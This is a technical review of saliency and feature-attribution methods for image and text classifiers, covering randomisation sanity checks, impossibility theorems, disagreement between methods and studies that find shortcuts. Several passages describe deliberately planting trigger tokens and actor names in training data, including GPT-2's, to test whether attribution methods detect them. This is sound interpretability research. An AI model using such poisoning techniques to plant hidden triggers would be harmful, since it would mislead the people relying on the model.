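| Method | Maps after the weights became random |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient, Grad-CAM | Changed |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changed |
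| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Still showed the object, but with scrambled signs |

In one example, a network estimated a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. Guided backpropagation produced almost the same picture for the trained network as for a completely random one. A doctor who saw the second picture could not tell from it that the network was unable to estimate age.

Grad-CAM's pass is less clear than it appears in the table. Measured by SSIM, its maps changed about as little as those of the two guided methods, so the pass depends on the other measures and on how the maps looked.

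In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network can only guess on new images. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation changed visibly this time, but it still marked most of a digit as evidence for the answer. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input again kept the digit's shape, but the signs of their attributions changed.

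### Why a random network can give a sensible map

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness. The detector uses no classifier and no training data, yet its output closely resembled some saliency maps, especially those of guided backpropagation. Edge detection on a photo of a bird outlines the bird, so a person who expects the classifier to use the bird may take the picture as confirmation that it does.

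Some of these edges come from the design of convolutional networks. In a network with a single 3-by-3 filter that passes its outputs through ReLUs and adds them up, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are on. Across an even patch of wall, the pattern of active ReLUs is the same everywhere, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern changes and so does the gradient, even if the filter's weights are random.

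Integrated Gradients and gradient times input keep the picture for another reason, which is that they multiply by the input. These made-up numbers for three pixels of a white digit on black show how:

| Pixel | Brightness | Trained gradient | Trained map | Random gradient | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Edge of the stroke | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
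| Centre of the stroke | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

A heatmap that ignores signs shows the same dark background and bright stroke for the trained network and the random one, even though the stroke counts for the class in the trained network and against it in the random one. Over many pixels, random gradients make the signs vary randomly, so the correlation between the signed maps falls to about zero.

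*A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) used this point to defend Integrated Gradients against an earlier paper by the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), which had ignored signs. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and with a black baseline these pixels get an attribution of zero whatever the network, which pushes the correlation towards 1. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4, roughly what they got by multiplying an image by two unrelated sets of random numbers. When they kept the signs, it dropped to zero.

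This is a better defense of the attribution values than of the heatmaps drawn from them. An unsigned heatmap from a random network still shows a neat digit, and Sundararajan and Taly agree that how software draws attributions needs more work.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, ran Integrated Gradients with and without multiplying by the input. On Inception, an image classifier, leaving out the multiplication roughly halved the similarity between the maps from before and after randomisation. On BERT, used to classify text, the median similarity was near zero either way. A word's score is the sum of the attributions over all the numbers in its embedding, so positive and negative values largely cancel and little of the input's own pattern survives.

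### Objections to the test

A random network still responds to its input. The digit is the only thing in an MNIST picture, so a faithful map of either a trained or a random network could reasonably highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that similar maps from the two networks may therefore reflect the task rather than a fault in the method. ImageNet photographs, which mostly show one centred object, could have the same problem.

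Researchers designed tasks in which a trained network has to single something out. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits, and the network had to tell which digits were incomplete. In another, they paired photographs from two groups of classes, for example an espresso and a baboon, and always took the label from the first group. They trained a ResNet-18 network on these pairs to an accuracy of about 77%. Guided backpropagation passed this test because, like the plain gradient, it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, while both methods' maps for a random network covered both photographs.

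The evidence consists of example maps without similarity scores, but it shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. The original worry remains, because a developer who works with ordinary photographs may still get nearly the same map from a working network and a random one.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. A program that ignored both the classifier and the image and drew fresh random noise each time would score almost perfectly, because its maps before and after randomization would be unrelated. The test therefore favours noisy methods, including the plain gradient.

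Binder and colleagues also show that a faithful map should stay partly the same when some of a network's weights are randomised. Randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones unchanged, and if those never responded to the grass in a photograph, the layers above them can't respond to it either. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If one region of a feature map is ten times as active as another of equal size, the weaker region would contribute more to a neuron above them only about 6% of the time under random weights. Networks such as ResNet also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When single layers of a ResNet-34 were randomised, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so little change in the maps was to be expected.

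In occlusion tests that replaced highlighted patches with blurred ones, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. This is the reverse of their order in the randomisation test. The result is weak support for guided backpropagation, because any map that outlines the main object could do well when the test blurs whole patches of that object.

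Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, revised the test in two ways. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, which takes away some of the advantage of noisy methods. The other drops the comparison of maps. It measures how complex a map is, using the entropy of a histogram of its attributions, and expects a fully random network to produce a more complex one:

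score = (complexity after − complexity before) / complexity before

If complexity rises from 2 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. On this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, but no method was best across all the networks and datasets. In some settings, random attributions narrowly beat Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or LRP's ε-rule.

The complexity score ignores where the attributions are, because it is computed from a histogram. Two maps that highlight opposite corners of a photograph can be equally complex, and the method would then score 0 even though its map had changed completely. Hedström and colleagues also checked how consistently each version of the test behaved when they disturbed the inputs or the networks. The original and both revisions scored between 0.52 and 0.74 out of 1, so the revisions are at best a modest improvement.

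### What a pass and a fail mean

Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only as a yes-or-no check of whether randomising the weights affects the map. That seems right, and it makes some failures more serious than others. A map cannot show what the network learned if it stays the same when every weight is randomised, provided that the comparison keeps the signs of the map's values and the task gives a trained network something to single out. Some similarity is expected when only the top layers are randomised.

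*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) describes a variant of LRP and tests it by randomising the last three feed-forward layers of VGG16. It reports a rank correlation of about 1.00 between the maps before and after randomisation. The paper cites the objections of Binder and colleagues and treats the test as one diagnostic among several. But those three layers turn the network's features into class scores, so maps that ignore them can hardly explain why the output was one class rather than another.

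Passing the weight test is weaker evidence about a method than failing it. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a method that looks for pixels sufficient to preserve a network's output. On 100 ImageNet photographs, its masks for a trained and a fully random network had a correlation of 0.278 and an IoU of 0.042. The masks clearly depend on the network's weights, but this doesn't show that they pick the right pixels. Random noise could have passed as easily. Hedström and colleagues found that the explanations from every method they tested changed at least somewhat when the weights were randomized, so the yes-or-no version of the test ruled out none of the methods. Sarpong and Commey call the checks necessary but not sufficient. Researchers still use them, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the weight test and its variants among the measures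 of fidelity to the model.

### Planting words that decide the label

A stricter test has to know which features the classifier uses. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* arranges this for text by planting shortcuts in the training data:

1. Copy some of the texts, insert invented tokens such as "#0" and "#1", and let those tokens decide the labels. The training set grows by 20%.
2. Train one model on the enlarged data and another on the original data.
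3. Check that the first model labels new planted texts almost perfectly and that the second does no better than chance.
4. Have each saliency method rank the tokens, and count how many of the top places go to planted ones.

The third step makes the right answer known. The models trained with shortcuts got at least 99.7% of the planted texts right, and the others got 50%. Results were very similar for texts in which the shortcut contradicted the original label.

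The tests used three kinds of planted shortcut. In the single-token shortcut, the presence of "#0" or "#1" determines the label. In the token-in-context shortcut, "#0" or "#1" determines the label only if another special token is also present. In the ordered-pair shortcut, both "#0" and "#1" appear, and the first one determines the label. The last two kinds resemble ratings such as "3 out of 10", where "3" means little without "out of 10".

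The table gives the results for short film reviews. A score of 1 means that the planted tokens always ranked highest. For two-token shortcuts, a score of 0.5 means that the method ranked one of the two planted tokens in the top two on average.

| Method | LSTM: single | LSTM: in context | LSTM: pair | BERT: single | BERT: in context | BERT: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient (L2) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
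| Mean gradient | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The best method depends on the model. When the right answer was a single token, gradient times input always found it in the LSTM but usually missed it in BERT. The length of the gradient was nearly perfect for BERT, but when the answer was a pair of tokens, it tended to find only one of them in the LSTM. The researchers suspect that BERT's residual connections, which work like the skip connections in ResNet, make its gradients less noisy.

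Small settings affected scores as much as the choice of method did. On BERT, taking the mean of the gradient instead of its length cut the score for a single token from 0.99 to 0.41. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 on ordered pairs with a mask token as its baseline and 0.14 with padding. Increasing its number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference, so rough calculation probably doesn't explain its weak results on BERT.

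Harder shortcuts and longer texts revealed weaknesses that did not appear in the easy case. For the LSTM, gradient times input found all the single-token shortcuts in long IMDb reviews but scored only 0.35 on shortcuts that depended on a token's context. When LIME was applied to BERT's classifications of toxic comments, increasing its samples from 100 to 3,000 raised its score from 0.67 to 1.00 on single-token shortcuts, but only from 0.54 to 0.59 on those that depended on context.

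These results also show that passing the randomisation test is weak evidence that a method will identify the right token. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients responded strongly when BERT's weights were randomised. Here, when the method explained the class score of the same kind of model, it ranked the single planted token first in 29% to 79% of short reviews, depending on the baseline.

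All the figures come from a single training run, so small differences between methods may not recur in another run. Gradient length has no sign, so it can't show which label "#0" supports. The planted tokens were also new to the models' vocabularies. A real shortcut consists of ordinary words that also occur elsewhere, and those might be harder to pick out.

### Joining sentences of different classes

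Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, avoid retraining by adapting the mosaic test for images. They join sentences that a model already classifies correctly, half from one class and half from others, and make a map for the first class. Positive attributions should fall on sentences of that class and negative ones on the rest. After adjusting for sentence length, the score is

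TextFocus = size of the correctly placed attributions / size of all attributions

Suppose the chosen class is "negative". If a negative sentence gets attributions of +6 and −1 and a positive sentence gets +1 and −2, the score is (6 + 2)/10 = 0.8. Random attributions would score about 0.5.

The models were versions of DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT.

| Method | Short film reviews | IMDb reviews | Emotions in tweets |
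|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Mean gradient, gradient times input, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

Gradient SHAP averages gradients at random points between a baseline and the input. As a check, Mariotti and colleagues also scored Integrated Gradients on a randomised network, where it averaged 0.51.

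The poor result for gradients is consistent with the planted-shortcut tests, because Mariotti and colleagues used the mean gradient, which did badly in those tests too. Integrated Gradients looks much better here than it did there. The models and baselines differ, but this test is also easier, because a map only has to find the right sentence, and highlighting "the" in that sentence counts as much as highlighting "gorgeous".

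The right answer is also less certain than with planted tokens. A positive review may criticise the acting, and a faithful map for "negative" would then highlight that criticism and get a lower score. Using only sentences that the model classifies correctly reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### Planting names in a language model's training data

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a more natural shortcut in GPT-2, an early language model. They trained it to classify film reviews after inserting one actor's name into a few positive reviews and another's into a few negative ones. The planted names appeared in about 0.3% of the training reviews. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the "negative" actor's name replaced the original one, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% when the "positive" actor's name did.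 When the planted names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, GPT-2 misclassified every review containing the name associated with the opposite label.

Researchers tested saliency methods on 1,000 positive reviews, explaining each one twice, once with the planted name of the "negative" actor and once with a random name. A good method should give the planted name a clearly higher score, regardless of sign. LIME and the researchers' own method, Head-based Token Attribution, both separated planted from random names better than Integrated Gradients did. Planted names outscored random ones about as often with Head-based Token Attribution as with LIME, but the gap between the two groups was wider with Head-based Token Attribution.

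The method selects attention heads (the separate attention calculations that run side by side in each layer) whose output strongly favours one label. For each token, it multiplies the attention weight by how far the information from that token pushes the answer towards that label. This takes one forward pass, whereas LIME uses 3,000 altered reviews. The misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 30 points, and switching off the selected heads reduced that loss to 6 points, which is good evidence that GPT-2 was using those heads to apply the shortcut.

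Eshuijs and colleagues designed the method after studying how GPT-2 processes these names, so a test on the same kind of name favours it. They also warn that the method gives high scores to the place where information has collected. In "4/10" it scores "10" above "4", which is reasonable because the rating is clear only at the end. But if a model processes a whole sentence correctly and collects its meaning at the full stop, the map could highlight the full stop.

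## Proven limits, disagreement between methods and instability

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves limits for whole families of methods and models, whereas a planted token tests a method on one trained model at a time. A user might look at a feature's attribution to learn how the output would respond to a small change in that feature, for example whether fading a watermark on an X-ray would change the predicted probability of disease. The paper proves that, for rich enough models, a method that is both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients or SHAP, cannot guarantee a better answer than random guessing.

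When a model's score is a sum of functions that each use one feature, a method is linear in this sense if it gives each feature the attribution that feature would get if its function were the whole model.

### One attribution for different behaviours

If a model has a single feature t, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, completeness requires the attribution to t to equal the model's output at 2 minus its output at 0.

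| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution | Slope at 2 | Output at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(t, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| max(0, t − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Distance between t and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The first two functions both rise by 1 between 0 and 2, so both get an attribution of 1. But at t = 2 the first is flat and the second is rising, so lowering t to 1.5 leaves the first unchanged and halves the second. The third function gets an attribution of 0, although at t = 2 it rises as steeply as the second. Neither a positive attribution nor a zero one therefore shows whether a small change in t would matter.

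The first function is the saturation example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), written another way. Integrated Gradients benefited there from using the whole path from the baseline. But if the question is what happens near t = 2, the early part of the path is irrelevant, and the gradient gives the right answer for all three functions.

The general proof constructs such a pair for any attribution and any two behaviours near the input, such as rising and flat. Each model uses only the feature in question and has one of the chosen behaviours near the input. Farther away, its output changes so that the difference between its values at the input and the baseline equals the chosen attribution. Every complete and linear method must assign the feature that attribution in both models, so no rule based on the attribution can tell them apart.

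The construction needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary over an interval around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside that interval. A black baseline satisfies this for a bright pixel.
- The class of models includes functions that combine the chosen behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks can represent any function made of such pieces. Linear models cannot, and most attribution methods describe those correctly.

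The proof covers continuous features, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to discrete features with more than a few values. A feature that records whether a word is present or deleted has only two values, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the effect of deleting a word.

### What the theorem leaves open

Suppose a user has to decide whether a model is rising or flat. The theorem implies that the user's chance of being right on the least favourable rising model and their chance of being right on the least favourable flat model add up to at most 1. By this measure the user can do no better than random guessing, since a coin toss already achieves 0.5 + 0.5. Always answering "rising" also reaches the limit, with 1 + 0.

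This result covers worst cases, and training may rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculated an average for a simple family of functions, axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, for the baselines they considered, the sign of the attribution contradicts the slope in 25% to 50% of cases. That is a high error rate for such simple functions, but the sign is still right more often than not.

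The evidence for trained networks is experimental. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three made up of small images. They moved single features by up to 10% of their range and recorded the output. Then they tested whether attributions could predict which direction of change would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all.

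SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing, so completeness and linearity cannot fully explain the poor results there. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the image experiments tested ten individual pixels per image, so they don't show how well a map predicts the effect of changing a whole region.

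Integrated Gradients is meant to measure contribution, not sensitivity, and the theorem doesn't make its contributions wrong. But people do infer sensitivity from contribution. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who analyzed cancer trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the result.

Their remedy is to settle on an exact question and answer it by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. To find out whether an output is sensitive to one feature, a tester can try n random values of it within a range δ. By their formula,

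chance of detecting a sensitive model = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the smallest change in output that matters and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, each try has a 40% chance of success, and five tries detect the sensitivity about 92% of the time. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%.

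Swapping the laterality markers on COVID-19 X-rays was a query of this kind. It tested a realistic change to a whole marker, which takes far fewer model runs than trying every combination of its pixels. A saliency map can still help beforehand by suggesting which marker to swap.

### Rankings that depend on the training run

A different limit applies to anyone who wants one ranking of features to hold for every model trained on the same data. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are strongly correlated, such a ranking cannot have all of three properties:

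- **Faithful:** it agrees with the attributions of each model.
- **Stable:** it is the same for every training run.
- **Complete:** it puts every pair of features in order. (This has nothing to do with completeness in the sense of attributions that add up.)

The proof can be illustrated with the earlier example of two hospitals whose X-rays differ in marker letter and border style. A classifier can learn to use either feature. One training run can produce a classifier that relies more on the letter, and another run with a different random seed can produce one that relies more on the border. A complete ranking has to put one feature first. If it puts the letter first, stability requires the same order for the second classifier, which is unfaithful because that classifier relies more on the border. If it puts the border first, the ranking is unfaithful to the first classifier for the same reason.

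Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The proof's only premise is that training can produce two models that rank the features in opposite orders. They also argue that ordinary training makes this unavoidable for interchangeable features, though they acknowledge that part of this argument is informal.

In their survey of 77 public datasets, rankings were unstable in 68%. In simulations with two features of equal true effect, retraining reversed the features' order about half the time. It is less clear how large a difference in effect prevents this. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2, reversals occur 48% of the time in one of their tables and never in another.

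The proposed solution, DASH, trains at least 25 models, averages their attributions and reports a tie where features are interchangeable, which gives up completeness. It suits a researcher who wants to know which features carry information about a disease. But for a hospital that has bought one classifier, an average that ties the letter with the border would hide that its classifier relies on the letter. For that hospital, a map that changes when the supplier retrains the model may be correct.

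The result applies less directly to saliency maps than its title suggests, because it concerns importance averaged over a dataset, for features that mean the same thing in every input. Income is such a feature, but the pixel in row 100, column 80 may show a dog's ear in one photograph and a sofa in the next. The theorem fits pixels better in aligned images such as chest X-rays, and it fits words better when a model treats each word of the vocabulary as a feature.

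Caraker and colleagues argue that explanations of single inputs are on average at least as unstable as the overall rankings, because averaging over inputs removes noise. This assumes that averaging leaves the gap in importance between two features unchanged, which often isn't true. "Great" and "excellent" may be equally important across a collection of reviews, so that retrained models are about equally likely to rank either word first. But in a review that contains only "great", every retrained model could still rank "great" higher. The four-line proof also applies to a single photograph if two retrained classifiers rank two of its regions in opposite orders, but this has to be checked.

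### How often methods disagree

Two methods can highlight different parts of the same input, even when they explain the same model. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) named this problem and measured it, after interviews with data scientists about what they would count as disagreement. Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlations for six methods on four benchmarks were below 0.5, even between methods that people widely treat as interchangeable.

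Sarpong and Commey think that much of this disagreement is uninformative because the methods compute different quantities, as the gradient and Integrated Gradients do for min(t, 1). Before drawing conclusions, they would check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, and then compare how each treats missing features. But if one method ranks the features differently from run to run with the same settings, it is unstable. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) adds that the choice of baseline and the way the maps are drawn lead to misreadings.

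The data scientists questioned in the 2022 study also had no principled, established way to resolve such conflicts. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) changes the model instead, adding agreement between explanation methods to the training objective and letting the developer decide how much disagreement to accept. This reduces the conflict users see, but it produces a new model and doesn't show which explanation of the old one was right. Agreement is also weak evidence of faithfulness when methods share a flaw. For example, two methods that use a black baseline can both assign no importance to a black cat's pixels, even when the classifier relied on them.

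### Conflicting maps in medicine

da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, measured the overlap between maps of breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The study applied five methods to three networks that classify small patches of microscope slides. It used the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. If two highlights cover 100 pixels each and share 71, their Dice coefficient is 0.71.

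Grad-CAM++ and a version of LIME averaged over three segmentations had the highest average Dice coefficient of any pair of methods. The lowest was 0.52, between Grad-CAM and LIME on square grids. Da Silva takes values above 0.65 as a sign that methods are converging on the features that matter. Whether such values show convergence depends on the size of the highlights, because two unrelated highlights that each cover half of a patch would have a Dice coefficient of about 0.5 by chance.

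| Method | Overlap with pathologists' outlines (IoU, best network) | Average fall in probability when top pixels are removed | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| LIME, average of three segmentations | 0.49 | 0.53 | 31.7 |
| SHAP (DeepExplainer) | 0.46 | 0.61 | 14.2 |
| LIME, square grids | 0.44 | 0.49 | 8.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

Grad-CAM++ agreed best with the pathologists, and SHAP did best on the deletion test, so a hospital's choice of map would depend on which measure it used. The deletion test is the better guide to faithfulness, despite its weaknesses, because agreement with pathologists measures plausibility. Grad-CAM++'s lead over SHAP in that agreement is uncertain. The reported confidence intervals are far apart, but da Silva's significance test did not confirm the difference.

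da Silva proposes showing pathologists the regions that at least two of the three most similar methods highlight, and flagging the rest for review. This would filter out the quirks of a single method. It could also demote a shortcut that only one method detected, such as the identification codes on scanned pages. Nobody has yet tested the proposal with pathologists.

Intensive-care staff seem less troubled by conflicting explanations than researchers are. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australia about a tool that predicts when a patient will deteriorate. They showed them two cases, each with the top three factors from each of two explanation methods. In one case, the vital sign that triggered the alarm was ranked first by one method and left out by the other. In the other, both methods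 included it but at different ranks.

The participants did not see the conflict as a major concern if the alert was accurate, because an alert sends them to the bedside to examine the patient whatever reason the explanation gives. Several said they trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior doctor chose between the methods by plausibility, preferring the one that fitted what he or she already believed.

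The explanations in these interviews listed items from patient records rather than image regions, and every alert was correct. Da Silva likewise compared maps with the pathologists' outlines only on tumour patches that the network had classified correctly. Neither study therefore covers cases where the classifier is wrong, which is when a misleading explanation could do the most harm.

### Maps that change while the prediction does not

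A saliency map can also change when the classifier's output does not. This can happen when the software that encodes images shifts every pixel value by a constant. Suppose a classifier's score is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are pixel values and black is encoded as 0. If a developer adds 1 to every pixel value and subtracts 2 from the score to compensate, every picture keeps the same score.

| | Original encoding | Shifted encoding |
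|---|---|---|
| The same picture | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Score | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

With a baseline of zeros, the black second pixel goes from no credit to a third of the total, because zero no longer means black in the shifted encoding. Shifting the baseline with the encoding restores the map, but a user whose software defaults to zeros would see no sign that anything was wrong.

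Noise too faint to see can have a similar effect, because the gradient of a ReLU can jump from 0 to 1 while its output hardly moves. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, relate this to curvature, meaning how quickly the slope changes. For a model with one layer and a smooth activation function H, they show that

change in the gradient map ≤ (greatest curvature of H) × (length of the weight vector)² × (change in the input)

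A similar limit can be derived for Integrated Gradients. Ordinary ReLU networks have sharp corners where curvature has no finite value, so the formula motivates the proposed method but does not provide a guarantee. People can also deliberately manipulate saliency maps without changing the predicted label.

A saliency map can legitimately change between similar inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a proof by Fokkema and colleagues that methods whose attributions vary continuously with the input can give wrong advice near a decision boundary, where the best direction in which to change a feature switches. A map that stayed the same across the boundary would not show this switch.

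Bhusal and colleagues tried to make saliency maps more stable through training. They used adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify images correctly even after small alterations designed to cause errors, and added a block that blurs the network's early feature maps and mixes the result back in. Maps from these networks changed less when the researchers added noise to the image. A second measure compares how much the map changes with how much the class scores change, and lower is better.

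| Dataset | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: adversarial | Accuracy: adversarial with blurring | Instability: ordinary | Instability: adversarial | Instability: adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

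The instability figures are for gradient maps. Blurring partly reversed the increase in instability from adversarial training, but ordinary training still gave the lowest instability on all three datasets. The measure may partly explain this result. If adversarial training makes the class scores change less, the ratio can get worse even when the maps are steadier. The loss of accuracy is harder to dismiss. It was almost 30 percentage points on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished classes.

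Scores on the ROAD deletion test stayed about the same or improved in most comparisons, but this is weak evidence of faithfulness because the test tends to give smoother maps better scores.

Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps from the three kinds of network, using images from Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. The students rated how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that the map made them trust the classification. The average was 2.02 for ordinary training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with blurring added. The students trusted the cleaner maps more, although the networks that produced them were about ten percentage points less accurate on unaltered images.

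## Finding faults in a classifier

Developers often use saliency maps to look for reasons to distrust a classifier that does well on its test images. They look through many maps for something odd, guess which feature the classifier is using, then change that feature in the input and measure how the output changes.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues built a faulty classifier on purpose to see whether LIME would reveal the fault. They trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

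In "Why Should I Trust You?", 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course saw ten predictions by a classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. Eight were correct, but the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students answered the same questions about the classifier before and after seeing LIME's explanations of those predictions.

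| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but no comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, and being asked the same questions again may have raised doubts by itself. The fault was also easy to find, because snow is something people can point to in a picture and name, and both mistakes were clues to it.

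The same paper also describes a fault that nobody had planted. A classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism got 94.0% of its test posts right, but only 57.3% of a set of websites on the same subjects. It had relied on features such as message headers and authors' names. A version trained without many of these features scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the websites, so the worse classifier had the higher test accuracy. Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning saw up to six highlighted words in each of six posts, and most picked the better classifier. Other workers marked words for the worse classifier to ignore. Three rounds of this took just under 11 minutes and made that classifier much more accurate on the websites.

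The workers did better when a program chose which posts to show them. The program gives more weight to words that matter in many posts, and at each step it picks the post that adds the most weight not yet covered. If the same header words are highlighted in two posts, it shows only one of them. This works because the same words recur across posts, whereas superpixels don't recur across images. Ribeiro and colleagues left the problem of choosing images to later work.

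### The mark on the horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compares a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that works from statistics about small patches of the image. On PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs, the two recognised horses almost equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older classifier.

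The network's LRP maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a copyright mark. When the researchers removed the mark from a horse photograph, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's answer hardly changed. When they added the mark to a picture of a sports car, the older classifier's answer changed to "horse".

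Inspecting maps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed a way to sort them, called spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, and divide them into groups with few links between them.
4. Have a person inspect the groups that stand out.

The number of groups can be estimated from the eigenvalues of a matrix that records the links between maps. Suppose six maps form two separate groups of three, with every map linked to the other two in its group. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the two zeros indicate two groups. Adding one link between the groups changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one zero remains, but the jump from 0.44 to 3 after the second value still suggests two groups.

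SpRAy found four groups of saliency maps for the older classifier's horse photographs. One group highlighted horses and riders, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two highlighted the copyright mark, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. The mark appears in two groups because SpRAy compares where the highlights fall. It would probably have more trouble finding a shortcut that appears in a different place in every photograph.

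SpRAy also exposed a fault in the deep network. The software that prepared the training photographs padded them into squares by repeating their border pixels, which added plain blue areas to many pictures of aeroplanes. The network had learned to use these areas as evidence for "aeroplane", and changing the padding strongly affected its output. The researchers had missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand.

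### Hospital markings on X-rays

One training set in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* took its positive images from scientific publications and websites and its negative images from a single American hospital. A classifier could therefore use any consistent difference between the sources as a shortcut. The classifiers' saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted laterality markers, the image edges and the shoulders.

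In one pair of images, swapping the markers lowered the log-odds of COVID-19 by 5.63 for the positive image and raised them by 13.85 for the negative one, multiplying the negative image's odds by about a million. A highlight on the shoulders could mean that the network used their position, their brightness or something else in that part of the image. In positive images the shoulders tended to sit at the upper border, so the researchers tested position by moving the shoulders of a negative image into the top corners. The log-odds rose by 6.57, significantly more than when they moved random patches of the same size to the same corners.

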